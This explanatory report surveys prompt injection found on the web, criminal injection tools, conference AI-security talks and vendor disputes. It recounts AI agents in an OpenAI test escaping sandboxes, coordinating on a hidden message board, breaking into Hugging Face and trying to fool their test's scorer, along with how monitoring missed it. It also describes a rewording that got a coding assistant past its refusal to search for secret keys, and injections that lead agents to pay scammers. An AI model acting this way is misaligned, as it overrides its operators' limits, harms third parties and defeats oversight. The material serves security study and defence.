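To test whether such text works, the researchers asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections, each page in four formats. The models obeyed in 81 of 5,200 runs. Small models given plain text obeyed most often, in 8% of runs, perhaps because removing a page's formatting also removes the clues that a passage was hidden. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and obeyed it anyway. The models only had to write summaries, so the test doesn't show whether an agent would have gone on to do any damage.

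### Pranks, experiments and fraud

Google found a similar mixture of pranks, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away. One website tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading. The few attempts at data theft were crude, and Google described one as a site owner's experiment. Some sites contained commands to delete all the files on a user's machine, but Google thought these were unlikely to work. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

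Unit 42's figures look more alarming, with data destruction the aim in 14.2% of its detections, second only to irrelevant output at 28.6%. But Unit 42 rates severity by the action requested, without estimating its chance of success. A hidden line telling an AI system to delete its database counts as critical, even if no system that can delete a database ever reads it.

One page Unit 42 found does look like the work of a criminal. It sold "military glasses" at a fake discount and contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI ad checker approve it, some in other languages or in code. Unit 42 calls this the first real-world "bypass" of AI ad review in a heading, but says in the article that it knows of no confirmed success against a working ad checker.

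Sewani presents all ten of Forcepoint's pages as attacks, which is doubtful for several of them. The page listed as an attempt to steal a key also tells AI systems not to "spit out the flag". In hacking contests, a flag is the secret players have to find, so the page may be a puzzle whose author didn't want players to use AI. Another page asks for a poem about corn, and a third has its injection in a comment labelled "AI funnies". The page with the $5,000 PayPal instructions is much more like fraud, although Sewani doesn't show that an agent sent the money.

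The pages that Palo Alto Networks and Forcepoint found were real, but both companies sell protection against these attacks and so have a commercial reason to describe the pages as dangerous. Sewani calls injection on the web "actively weaponized", while Khodayari and colleagues, who worked from a far larger collection, call it "not yet a dominant threat".

### Is the threat growing?

Google's 32% rise is the best published sign of growth, but it is hard to interpret without the number of cases, because an increase from 50 pages to 66 would also be 32%. Google still expected attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents can now do more and criminals are using AI to cut their costs.

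Khodayari and colleagues found that much of the text was old. Of the pages for which they could get a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection. But they started with pages that still had one in October 2025, which left out any injections that site owners had removed before then, so the figure doesn't show how long a typical injection lasts.

Neither study found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Google mostly saw individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks. In an April 2026 paper, Khodayari and colleagues reported repeated templates but no evidence of coordination.

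These searches would miss some of the most dangerous attacks. Common Crawl doesn't include private email, calendar invitations or most social media, and researchers' most damaging demonstrations often began with an email or invitation. A criminal can also show hostile text only to visitors that look like AI agents and give everyone else, including Common Crawl, a harmless page. The searches are therefore good evidence that most injected text on the public web is crude, but they do little to rule out better attacks elsewhere.

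### Pages aimed at agents that can pay

Later evidence shows more organisation. In July 2026, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described two campaigns. One used a website that posed as documentation for a Python package:

1. The attacker filled the page with keywords so that it would rank highly when a coding agent searched for help.
2. Hidden text, and data meant for search engines, told the agent that it had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error.
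3. The page offered payment by card or about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency.
4. A visitor who paid in cryptocurrency received a fake key.

Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that the low price might be deliberate, to stay within agents' spending limits and avoid fraud alerts.

Zscaler built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, and ran it on 26 models with no real money at risk. The agent paid when running on four of them: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other campaign used a fake version of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. No model accepted the fake site when the real one was also available. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page provided.

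These results are better described as a demonstration using real hostile pages than as "measurable real-world impact", the phrase used by Zscaler, which also sells security products. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but SC Media reported that none matched the amount requested on the page. Even a matching payment wouldn't prove that an agent had followed the instructions, because the page made the same offer to human developers.

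Others repeated Zscaler's finding as a stronger claim. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, lists financial losses among the results, but Zscaler's article doesn't establish any.

The campaign weakens the earlier picture of isolated experiments. Zscaler traced the fake documentation to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each linked to a similar website. One of those sites, which offered running shoes, was also among Unit 42's cases, where it had looked like a one-off. So at least one operator was running a coordinated campaign, though with fairly simple methods.

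Unit 42's and Forcepoint's lists both include the page with the $5,000 instructions, so adding the companies' totals together would count it twice.

### Injection tools for sale

Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes tools that criminals advertise on closed forums, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month. Proofpoint, which sells email security, found four kinds:

- An email generator hides instructions in white text on a white background.
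- A PDF generator puts them inside an ordinary-looking document, such as a non-disclosure agreement.
- A calendar tool presents them as a meeting agenda. The example invitation entered the victim's calendar before the victim had accepted it.
- A web page tool can put them in an advertisement, for instance in the text description of an image.

One sample PDF contained an instruction to send every Excel file to the attacker. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, did not flag the PDF because it contained no malicious code. But Proofpoint doubted that an agent would act on the instruction, because of where it was in the file.

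These tools show that some criminals expect to make money from prompt injection, perhaps only by selling the tools to others. Proofpoint called the methods experimental and had not seen anyone use them regularly or on a large scale. It attributed this to how well deceiving people still works, which gives criminals little reason to change. In the November article *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Underhill (2026) dates Proofpoint's research to July and notes that it hadn't established widespread exploitation.

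Other criminals offer hostile software and wait for people to install it. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reports that the security company ESET saw a big rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets. Agents may also install such software themselves. In August, TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported that this had happened inside corporate networks. Researchers had found unclaimed references in llms.txt files, which websites publish to guide AI systems, on 120 domains. Criminals could exploit these references to supply malware, but the finding does not describe a known criminal campaign.

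### Stolen keys and hijacked servers

Criminals can also profit from AI systems without fooling a model. An API key is a credential that lets software use an online service, and the provider normally bills the key's owner. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight found stolen keys powering an autonomous hacking tool sold on criminal forums. The keys' owners are victims even if all the tool's attacks fail. Bitsight also measured a 67% rise in chatter about AI agents, which is evidence of interest but not of attacks.

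ShadowRay 2.0 is a campaign against servers that run Ray, a program that spreads large computing jobs, such as training a model, across a group of machines called a cluster. Ray is designed to run the code it receives, so an attacker who can reach an unprotected cluster over the internet can make it run hostile code. The attackers turned clusters into a self-spreading botnet, a network of hijacked machines.

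Gal Elbaz and Avi Lumelsky of Oligo Security covered the campaign in a Black Hat talk in August 2026. Hayes (2026) reports in *Black Hat Day 1 Briefings Reveal the Agent Stack* that it had been active since September 2024 and that more than 200,000 servers remained exposed. Ray's maintainers dispute that the exposure is a vulnerability.

The figure of 200,000 is the number of possible targets, and Hayes doesn't say how many the attackers had taken over. Even so, a botnet of hijacked clusters is much stronger evidence of crime than hostile text on a web page. The attackers also had an easier task than someone trying to defraud an agent, because they didn't need a model to follow their instructions and could use a cluster's computing power as soon as they controlled it.

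## What have Black Hat and DEF CON shown about AI security?

Speakers at Black Hat and DEF CON have shown every year since 2023 that outsiders can break widely used AI products. Their main targets have changed from chatbots that give bad answers to agents that take harmful actions. The talks are a poor guide to how often such attacks succeed, because researchers who fail to break a product rarely get to present.

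### How each event chooses what to show

A review board selects Black Hat's main talks, called briefings, from proposals. Proposals for the August 2026 event were due by 20 March, according to Shostack + Friends' *Blackhat and Human Factors*, a post by a board member. The board tries to keep advertising out. Black Hat's *SecTor 2025 CFP Preparation Doc*, written for speakers at a sister event, asks whether the speaker's employer sells a solution to the problem being discussed and, if so, how the speaker will stay neutral.

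Companies can also buy time on the programme. Black Hat (2026) announced over 100 reviewed briefings and over 120 sponsored sessions, so "presented at Black Hat" doesn't necessarily mean the board chose the talk. Black Hat says its review process helps warn attendees of threats before they become widespread. That aim favours new attacks on famous products over careful measurements of old attacks.

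Volunteers run much more of the programme at DEF CON than at Black Hat. In 2025 DEF CON had 874 sessions across 61 tracks and villages, according to Semgrep's *Hacker Summer Camp 2026* (2026). Each village covers one subject, such as AI or bug bounties, and visitors can usually try things for themselves. Entry cost $520 to $600 in 2026, compared with $2,495 to $3,399 for Black Hat. Work does well in a village if visitors can take it apart and discuss it, whereas success in a contest depends on the scoring rules.

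Many of these talks are hard to check afterwards. Black Hat filmed 101 of its 110 briefings in 2025 but took seven months to release the recordings to the public, and about two-thirds of DEF CON's programme never became available. People who weren't in the room often have to rely on the abstract or a news report.

### From chatbots to agents

In 2023, Greshake and colleagues presented their work on indirect prompt injection at Black Hat in a talk called "Compromising LLMs: The Advent of AI Malware". The idea that a web page could hijack an assistant was only months old, and most assistants could do little besides search and write.

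At DEF CON that week, the AI Village ran its first Generative Red Team exercise, with support from the White House. The 2,244 participants attacked language models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, and held more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics. They got models to agree that 9 and 10 make 21, to invent facts, and to reveal a credit card number they had been told to keep secret. In almost every case the attacker was the person typing, and the model had no tools to misuse. The exercise was good evidence that ordinary visitors could get bad output from leading models, but it revealed little about what an outsider could do to someone else's assistant.

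The 2024 exercise required stronger evidence. Its 495 participants all attacked OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. One bad answer doesn't establish much about a model that answers differently each time, so participants had to show that OLMo behaved in ways its documentation didn't disclose. A panel decided which reports earned a cash reward.

Black Hat's talks that year were already about assistants with access to company data. Michael Bargury of Zenity gave two talks on Microsoft's Copilot. In one demonstration, an email from outside the company made Copilot give an employee the attacker's bank details in place of a supplier's. Black Hat also added a one-day AI Summit, which returned for its third year in 2026, according to The AI Summit (2026).

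By 2025, speakers were demonstrating attacks on AI agents. Lynch and Harang hijacked coding tools, and Nassi and colleagues used calendar invitations to control Gemini. At BSidesLV, a smaller conference held in Las Vegas the same week, speakers gave names to several attacks on MCP, such as "tool squatting". Semgrep observes that Black Hat talks had by then split between AI as a target and AI as a tool for finding flaws.

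AI agents dominated the 2026 programmes. The analyst firm Forrester (2026) called Black Hat "a code event through and through" and noted that deepfakes, social engineering and human error barely came up. Critical infrastructure and mobile security also got far less attention than AI. Since criminals still succeed by deceiving people, the programme is a better guide to what interests researchers and sponsors than to where most losses occur.

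### What the talk counts measure

The most quoted figure for 2026 comes from Rousseau, who counted 35 AI talks among Black Hat's 121 briefings, or 29%. The count includes talks about using AI to hack other things. Rousseau names 29 talks, under these headings:

| Subject | Talks named |
|---|---|
| Attacks on agents | 10 |
| AI as a hacking tool | 9 |
| Defences and frameworks | 6 |
| Attacks on AI platforms and infrastructure | 2 |
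| Policy and strategy | 2 |

Only 12 of the 29 talks are mainly about attacking AI systems, and some of the six on defence are about AI that helps security staff with work other than protecting AI systems. Rousseau compiled the list from the programme a week before the event, so it reflects what speakers planned to present.

Semgrep's study compares two years and covers more talks, 2,295 in all, from Black Hat, DEF CON and BSidesLV. Semgrep sorted all the talks using the same 27 topic categories, then used offensive and defensive vocabulary to decide whether each talk leaned toward offense or defense.

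| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI talks that leaned towards offence | 23 | 47 |
| AI talks that leaned towards defence | 19 | 17 |

A bigger programme doesn't explain the rise in offence. The three events had 1,123 talks in 2025 (874 + 249), which leaves 1,172 for 2026. Offensive AI talks therefore rose from about 2% of the total to 4%:

23 ÷ 1,123 ≈ 2.0%

47 ÷ 1,172 ≈ 4.0%

The fall in defensive talks, from 19 to 17, is too small to mean much.

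These figures also leave out most AI talks. In 2025, 105 talks at DEF CON alone had AI as a primary theme, but only 42 across all three events received either label. A talk on hijacking an agent and a talk on using an agent to find bugs in Chrome could both count as offence, so the doubling doesn't show that the number of talks on attacking AI systems doubled.

The wording of an abstract is weak evidence of what a speaker will say. Semgrep had transcripts of 556 talks from 2025 but only titles and abstracts for 2026. It describes an abstract as a pitch, and found that speakers were on average more sceptical on stage than in their abstracts. Some research also counts twice because it appears in both the Black Hat and DEF CON programmes, as Simcha Kosman's talk on ChatGPT's sandbox did.

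Both counts come from vendors that benefit if customers think the threat is growing. Rousseau's employer, Straiker, sells AI security, and Semgrep, which sponsored all three events, sells tools that scan code. Still, Rousseau and Semgrep published enough of their methods to show what they counted, and interest in AI did rise at all three events.

### The AI Village in 2026

The AI Village's main contest in 2026, HalCTF, tested how well an AI agent could hack without a person's help, whereas in the 2023 exercise people tested whether they could make a model misbehave. Competitors, alone or in teams of up to five, built an autonomous agent, packaged it and sent it to attack sandboxed challenges. Every agent had to use models through a central service, so nobody could win by buying more computing power.

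The village also held its first poster sessions, with 34 projects. Each hour-long block had two or three posters, with the authors there to answer questions, which gives visitors a better chance to probe a claim than a talk does. Several posters from the AI Village programme took prompt injection to places that get less attention than email and web pages:

- John Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC* concerned injections in the logs and alerts that security teams feed to AI tools.
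- Willie Zhang's *For Prompt Injection, Press 1* was about hacking voice agents over the phone.
- *MCParasite*, by Utku Yildirim and Ozgun Kultekin, covered poisoned tools and worms that spread between agents through MCP.
- *Poisoned Mandates* covered product descriptions that hijack shopping agents.

Larry Suto's *Block Means Yes* addressed a weakness in guard models used as filters. If a guard model blocks an answer only when it contains a secret, each refusal can confirm an attacker's guess. Rita Sabri's *Stop Pressing 1* set out to measure how often people approve an agent's actions without checking them, which Anthropic's 93% approval figure did not show.

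### OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in

In the most discussed talk of Black Hat 2026, on 5 August, Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton of OpenAI explained how the company's own agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before, an attack that nobody had planned. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the organisers had asked OpenAI to speak. The company gave the new details on stage three weeks before it published a full written account. Semgrep calls the talk a keynote, while noze's *OpenAI and Hugging Face at Black Hat 2026* (2026) lists it as a 40-minute briefing.

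OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a flag, as in a hacking contest. It had turned off its usual product safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work alone, in separate sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could all reach a shared service that downloaded software packages. In May, agents in training had already found that they could communicate by leaving files there.

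Part of the test was probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up, and they used a previously unknown flaw in the package service to reach the internet. There they found login details that Hugging Face users had exposed, and they broke into Hugging Face through further flaws. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. By 19 July agents had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

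*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

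The investigators also found that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, so that they could fool it. In July, OpenAI (2026) had said the models broke in to get the test's solutions, but METR found that agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the board. The agents had concluded from the test's published paper that the scorer would also check how they got each flag. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

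METR's evidence on motive is strong because the agents wrote down their reasons. But three people could not read all the material, so they relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the dates to be studied, which left out the earlier events in training and the later break-in to its own systems. METR and OpenAI also agreed to leave out the company's safeguards and response, and METR did not check the claims in the Black Hat talk, so the public account of how OpenAI missed the attack comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

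### Why didn't an alert stop it?

Forrester came away from the talk believing that none of the activity had triggered an alert. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, contradicts this. Staff and monitoring tools detected signs of trouble several times.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant this was |
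| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network, and staff traced this to the test and the board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed an outage of the package service, and staff found that agents had taken it over | OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the flaw and restarted cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A tool flagged unusual use of internal accounts | OpenAI began stopping the tests and investigating |

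The agents rebuilt the board on 8 July, using folder names instead of files. OpenAI's report mentions no alert during the attack on Hugging Face itself. That attack had ended six days before the alert on 19 July, and OpenAI connected the two events only on 20 July. It contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials it had found and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced some of them after its own break-in.

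The June decision is the hardest to defend, since staff had already identified both the board and the agents' route through the network. They may have been less alarmed because the test required agents to hack, which makes hacking alerts easy to dismiss unless the monitoring also distinguishes permitted targets from all others. The title of IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) fits this record better than Forrester's account does.

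OpenAI also had a tool that might have helped. In some of its products, a second model reviews risky actions before the agent takes them. OpenAI later ran a preliminary test of this reviewer on a sample of the agents' work, with the benefit of hindsight, and it flagged most of the dangerous actions. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that examining agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring" and wondered why leading labs didn't do it.

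### How it differs from prompt injection

A prompt injection needs an attacker, but nobody outside OpenAI wrote instructions for these agents. They pursued the goal of their assigned test by means OpenAI had not allowed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their behavior as "dangerous actions that no human directed".

Text from other agents did influence them. In one case, an agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real systems without authorisation, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI says agents didn't consistently distrust goals from their peers. An outsider who could write to such a board might exploit that weakness with an ordinary prompt injection, but the messages in this incident came from agents on the same tests.

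Training a model to ignore instructions in fetched content might have slowed the spread of the attack, but it wouldn't have removed the original incentive, which came from the task and from training that had sometimes rewarded cheating. Limits on access would help in both cases. Many of OpenAI's test environments shared one credential for the package service, which could reach the internet when the agents could not. An attacker who hijacked one agent by prompt injection could have used the same route.

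### How the audience received the talk

The room was packed, according to IANS's *Black Hat* (2026). tl;dr sec (2026), a newsletter by a colleague of the speakers, reported that the video had more than 500,000 views a week later. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recommended the video as short and full of information.

Dalton described the attack as an "unintended side effect" of testing advanced models, according to SC Media's *Black Hat 2026* (2026). Forrester objected that the effects, though unforeseen, came from incentives, tools and an environment that OpenAI had designed.

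Dalton mainly warned that criminals would soon use groups of agents in the same way and that defenders needed AI to keep up. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that he also said OpenAI was deliberately slowing its research to improve security. The warning about criminals is plausible, since these agents found new flaws and shared them quickly. But OpenAI sells the kind of models it was urging defenders to use, and its own staff had failed to act on a correct alert. Forrester doubted that most companies could investigate such an attack. OpenAI was using AI to search more than 7 billion log entries, with computing power that few others have.

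Alissa Abdullah, Mastercard's deputy chief security officer, said at the conference that many organisations racing to adopt AI still hadn't dealt with basic security problems, according to *AI agents are teaming up. People should too* (Fowler, 2026), an article on Mastercard's website. In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents discovered flaws that nobody had known about, but they also used passwords that people had left in public.

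## What do researchers and vendors dispute?

Researchers and vendors usually agree about what an attack did. They argue about whether the problem is new, whether the vendor has to fix it, and how much a demonstration reveals about real risk. They also disagree about the value of public testing and who should be allowed to use the most capable models.

### Is prompt injection a vulnerability in a product?

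John Russell, a cybersecurity engineer, reported four flaws in Microsoft's Copilot. They included using prompt injection to expose the system prompt, getting past the limits on uploads with an encoded file, and running commands in Copilot's sandbox. Microsoft closed the cases because the flaws "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities", according to HackingPassion. TecnetOne's *Copilot and Prompt Injection* describes the dispute as being about whether such flaws are actual threats or known limitations of language models.

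Microsoft pays $100 to $30,000 for flaws in Copilot, but only if the report demonstrates a qualifying security impact. It has a reasonable argument for this limit, since someone who reads a system prompt, or runs a command in a sandbox built for running commands, may not have harmed anyone. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives similar reasons for not paying for jailbreaks: they typically affect only the user's own session, and duplicates are hard to identify, which matters because only the first reporter gets the reward.

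Those reasons don't apply when an outsider attacks someone else's assistant, and Google's rules reflect this. Its later bounty programme offers base rewards of up to $20,000 for making a flagship product take a harmful action. An indirect prompt injection that unlocks a smart lock would qualify, according to Particle News' *Google launches dedicated AI bug bounty with rewards up to $30,000*. Google had already paid more than $430,000 for reports on its AI products, but its managers admitted that researchers had found the scope confusing, as TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reported.

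Researchers object that vendors can use "known issue" as an excuse to leave customers exposed. SC Media published the responses below to work presented at Black Hat in 2025.

| What researchers reported | How the vendor responded |
|---|---|
| Emails made an agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio send out customer records | Microsoft blocked the prompts used and paid a bounty |
| Hostile text in a project took control of Cursor | Cursor added optional safeguards but didn't fix the underlying problem |
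| A reworded request made Cursor search for secret keys it had refused to look for | Cursor called it a known issue and recommended changing the filter settings |

Michael Bargury of Zenity, which found the first and third flaws, said an attacker could get around Microsoft's fix by rephrasing the instructions. That supports the vendors' view that nobody can repair the model's tendency to follow such instructions. But an agent that answers strangers' emails doesn't need the ability to send them customer records, and a designer can remove it.

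The practice of assigning CVEs to AI flaws is also unsettled. EchoLeak has a CVE, although customers had nothing to install. There seems to be no public count of how often AI flaws receive one. The CVE Board (2025) discussed a draft guide in October 2025 on when prompt injection and similar problems should qualify. The working group that wrote it emphasised that most problems arise in the applications that use models, not in the models themselves. That favours the researchers' position, because an application has an owner who can change it. Zafran, a security vendor, argues in *No CVE, No Problem* that AI-specific problems take longer to fix after discovery because they lack identifiers.

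### The Ray flaw

The vendors' argument is easiest to test on CVE-2023-48022 because this flaw doesn't involve a model's behaviour. The ShadowRay attackers used it to run code on other people's Ray clusters. Researchers scored its severity 9.8 out of 10, according to eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay Vulnerability*.

Anyscale, which develops Ray, fixed four other flaws reported at the same time but not CVE-2023-48022, the missing login check. According to Plushcap, Anyscale considers this a design decision because Ray's security boundary is outside the cluster. Anyscale expects customers to keep strangers off the network. The official record, NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, is marked "Disputed" and includes the vendor's position that the report is irrelevant. Anyscale has since added token authentication, available from version 2.52.0, but customers have to turn it on, according to OSV's *CVE-2023-48022*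 (2023).

Anyscale's position is consistent and its documentation warns customers, but more than 200,000 servers are exposed, so the warning has not been enough. Anyscale could make the safe setting the default.

The CVE Program advises against assigning a CVE when outsiders can reach an installation only because someone set it up in an unsupported way. Under that guidance, Ray's flaw might never have received a CVE, even though criminals were exploiting it. At the October meeting, some suggested that a group with several perspectives should settle disputed records. Others preferred to keep both sides' views in the record and let each organisation decide.

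The tendency to follow injected text belongs to the model, but a product is vulnerable if an outsider can use that tendency to take its users' data. One way to test a particular case is to run the same injections against two products built on the same model. If only one leaks data, its design is at fault. Vendors have a much stronger case that their designs are not to blame if every design that can do the job leaks.

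### Are the problems new?

Bargury told the Black Hat audience in 2025, "It's the '90s all over again." At the same conference, Nathan Hamiel of Kudelski Security blamed the return of old vulnerabilities on bad security practices among companies building generative AI. Hamiel's colleague Nils Amiet described a flaw in CodeRabbit, an AI tool that reviews code. CodeRabbit ran other analysis programs on the code it received, and some of them could load outside data. The researchers used this flaw to steal secrets, including private keys. CodeRabbit has since fixed it.

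In a talk abstract reproduced by tl;dr sec, Sven Cattell, who leads DEF CON's AI Village, dates the first documented vulnerability in a machine-learning model to 2004. He complains that a new wave of "AI red teamers" doesn't know this history.

Security Magazine argues that the AI demonstrations of August 2026 were mostly about identity, credentials and privilege. It cites Verizon's 2025 data breach report, in which 22% of breaches began with compromised credentials. That is good evidence of how criminals have been getting in, but it can't show what AI agents will change, because few of the companies in a 2025 report would have given agents much access.

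The opposing argument is that agents break the assumptions behind the old defences. wal.sh's *DEF CON 34* lists a talk at the conference called "Your WAF Blocked Us, That Was The Exploit". A web application firewall (WAF) blocks hostile requests to a website and records them in a log. Security staff have long been able to treat a blocked request as a failed attack. But if an agent later reads the log to debug the site, the blocked text can act as a prompt injection.

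Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security gave two more examples at the Infosecurity Europe conference, as Poireault reported. Lists of approved commands have sometimes made attacks easier, because the agent already had permission to run the commands the attacker needed. In other cases, an agent's own output changed the limits of its sandbox.

Zenity found a new way around Cursor's refusals. Marina Simakov asked Cursor to find secret keys in a project, and it refused. Simakov then asked for "apples", defined as any text that started the way a common type of access token does, and Cursor found them. Ordinary file permissions wouldn't have this weakness, because they apply to a file whatever anyone calls it. Bargury's remedy is an old one: set hard limits that don't depend on wording.

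The dispute is partly about whether "the problem" means the attack or the remedy. Researchers could help settle it by studying confirmed incidents to see whether ordinary controls would have stopped each attack while still letting the agent do its job. If the controls would nearly always have done both, companies mainly need to apply what they already know. The firewall case suggests that companies first need to revise some of that knowledge, since the control worked and the attack still got through.

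### Do stage demonstrations reflect real risk?

Zenity's Copilot Studio attack targeted a replica of a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built. Tamir Ishay Sharbat of Zenity sent the replica a series of emails, and it replied with customer records without human involvement. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) calls Zenity's report "sobering reading", although its writer is instinctively suspicious of security researchers' reports after seeing too many overhyped ones.

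Both reactions are fair. Zenity configured the replica, so the demonstration doesn't show that McKinsey's own agent would have leaked anything. But Microsoft changed its product in response, which suggests the weakness wasn't just in the replica. The "apples" attack on Cursor depended on more assumptions. A company had to connect its internal bug tracker to a public support system and let Cursor act without approval.

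Some of the most striking results at DEF CON 34 also came from test systems. MCParasite passed an injection from one agent to another in 21 of 26 tests, all in controlled environments, according to AI Village. A test counted as a success only when the second agent made a tool call it shouldn't have made. *Poisoned Mandates* put hostile text in one product description and tested it on sample code for Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a system that lets agents shop on people's behalf. The injection got through eight points meant for human approval, including a one-time password, and produced a validly signed payment order that the user had never approved.

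This shows that a signature offers little protection if an attacker chose what the agent signed, but not that the attack would work at a real shop, where a bank might block the payment. The team works for Repello AI, a security company, so it has a commercial interest in the threat.

Researchers can reply that demonstrations give vendors time to act before criminals do, and that some of the techniques do spread. Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking a button sent the user's assistant a prompt that tried to make it remember the company as a trusted source. Researchers had demonstrated planted memories in 2024, and ordinary businesses were already using them for marketing, though this is far less serious than stealing data.

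Other demonstrated attacks have had no known victims. Varonis, a security company, found a Copilot flaw it called CoSnitch, the third in a year for which the attack started with a single link. According to United Nations University, neither Varonis nor Microsoft had evidence that anyone used it before the fix. Robert Hansen of Rude Evidence told a July 2026 forum held by the CVE Program (2026) that, for software in general, the number of published vulnerabilities was growing much faster than the number attackers use.

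Semgrep found speakers more sceptical about AI on stage than in their abstracts, which is a good reason to watch a talk before relying on its abstract. Talks may be more careful than abstracts, but the finding doesn't prove this, because Semgrep measured attitudes to AI rather than exaggeration. A speaker who ridicules an AI product's security could count as sceptical while exaggerating the danger of an attack.

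Conference speakers could make their results easier to judge by publishing how many attempts failed and which default settings they changed. A vendor that dismisses a demonstrated attack as unrealistic can search its own logs for signs of it and publish what it finds. Repeated searches that found nothing would strengthen the case that the attack is unrealistic, provided the logs recorded enough to reveal it.

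### Does public red teaming produce usable knowledge?

In February 2025, DEF CON's organisers and the University of Chicago released a report for policymakers, DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack* (Axios, *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says*, 2025). Its chapter "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit" includes an essay by Cattell, who had run the AI Village's public exercises in 2023 and 2024.

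Cattell argues that outsiders can't properly test a model when nobody has clearly stated what it should and shouldn't do. Developers' model cards are supposed to describe a model's uses and limits, but Cattell finds most inadequate. Even a large company can't test every input, so some problems will always remain unknown. Cattell wants developers to state the limits first and then run a programme for outsiders to report failures. Each report should explain the problem and include statistical evidence that it is too easy to cause.

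Suppose a developer states that its model refuses 99% of requests for malicious code. If a tester sends 100 new requests and gets one harmful answer, the result matches the claim. Five harmful answers would be good evidence against the claim, because a model that met it would produce five or more in only about one of every 290 such tests.

One argument for public exercises is their scale. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* describes the 2023 event as the largest of its kind. According to Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024), the main finding was that common tricks for manipulating people also got chatbots to ignore their rules. This was useful, but the results came out nearly eight months after the event, a long time for products that developers update often.

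The 2024 exercise came closer to what Cattell wants. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls it "less flashy and more procedural". The village paid 48 people a total of $7,850, an average of about $164 each, and the top earner had never heard of model evaluations before the event. Cattell thought some of the participants' security tests were better than existing ones. So even Cattell, the strongest critic of public red teaming, found that newcomers could contribute when they had a clear target. Gray Swan's contests, which also set clear targets, support this.

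The next Almanack, released in February 2026, was still critical. It describes global standards for AI red teaming as "largely performative" and calls for independent bodies to set them, according to the University of Chicago Harris (2026). Naz Bozdemir of HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, was more positive about the same conference, writing in *DEF CON 33* that speakers had moved on from defining red teaming to making it repeatable. AI Village lists a DEF CON 34 poster by Jessica Ji and Colin Shea-Blymyer on improving red teaming through better reports.

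Better reports will help only if companies have a way to receive them. Hamiel complained at Black Hat that AI companies say they take security seriously but provide no way to report vulnerabilities. Cattell points to US medical device regulation as a model. It is vague about testing before release but detailed about how manufacturers must handle reports of flaws.

Public red teaming would be worthwhile if outsiders regularly found problems that the developers' own tests had missed. The number of conversations or successful tricks doesn't show whether this happens. It would be more useful to record, for each finding, whether the developer already knew about it, whether they could reproduce it, and whether their fix still worked when the prompt was reworded.

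### Should access to powerful models be limited?

The AI Village's keynote panel at DEF CON 34, "The Defender's Dilemma", was about how to release models that help both attackers and defenders. According to AI Village's *Navigating the future of Dual-Use AI at DEFCON 34* (2026), the panellists were Heather Adkins of Google, Jason Clinton of Anthropic and the security writer Bruce Schneier. The village summed up the argument as whether limits protect defenders or give attackers the advantage.

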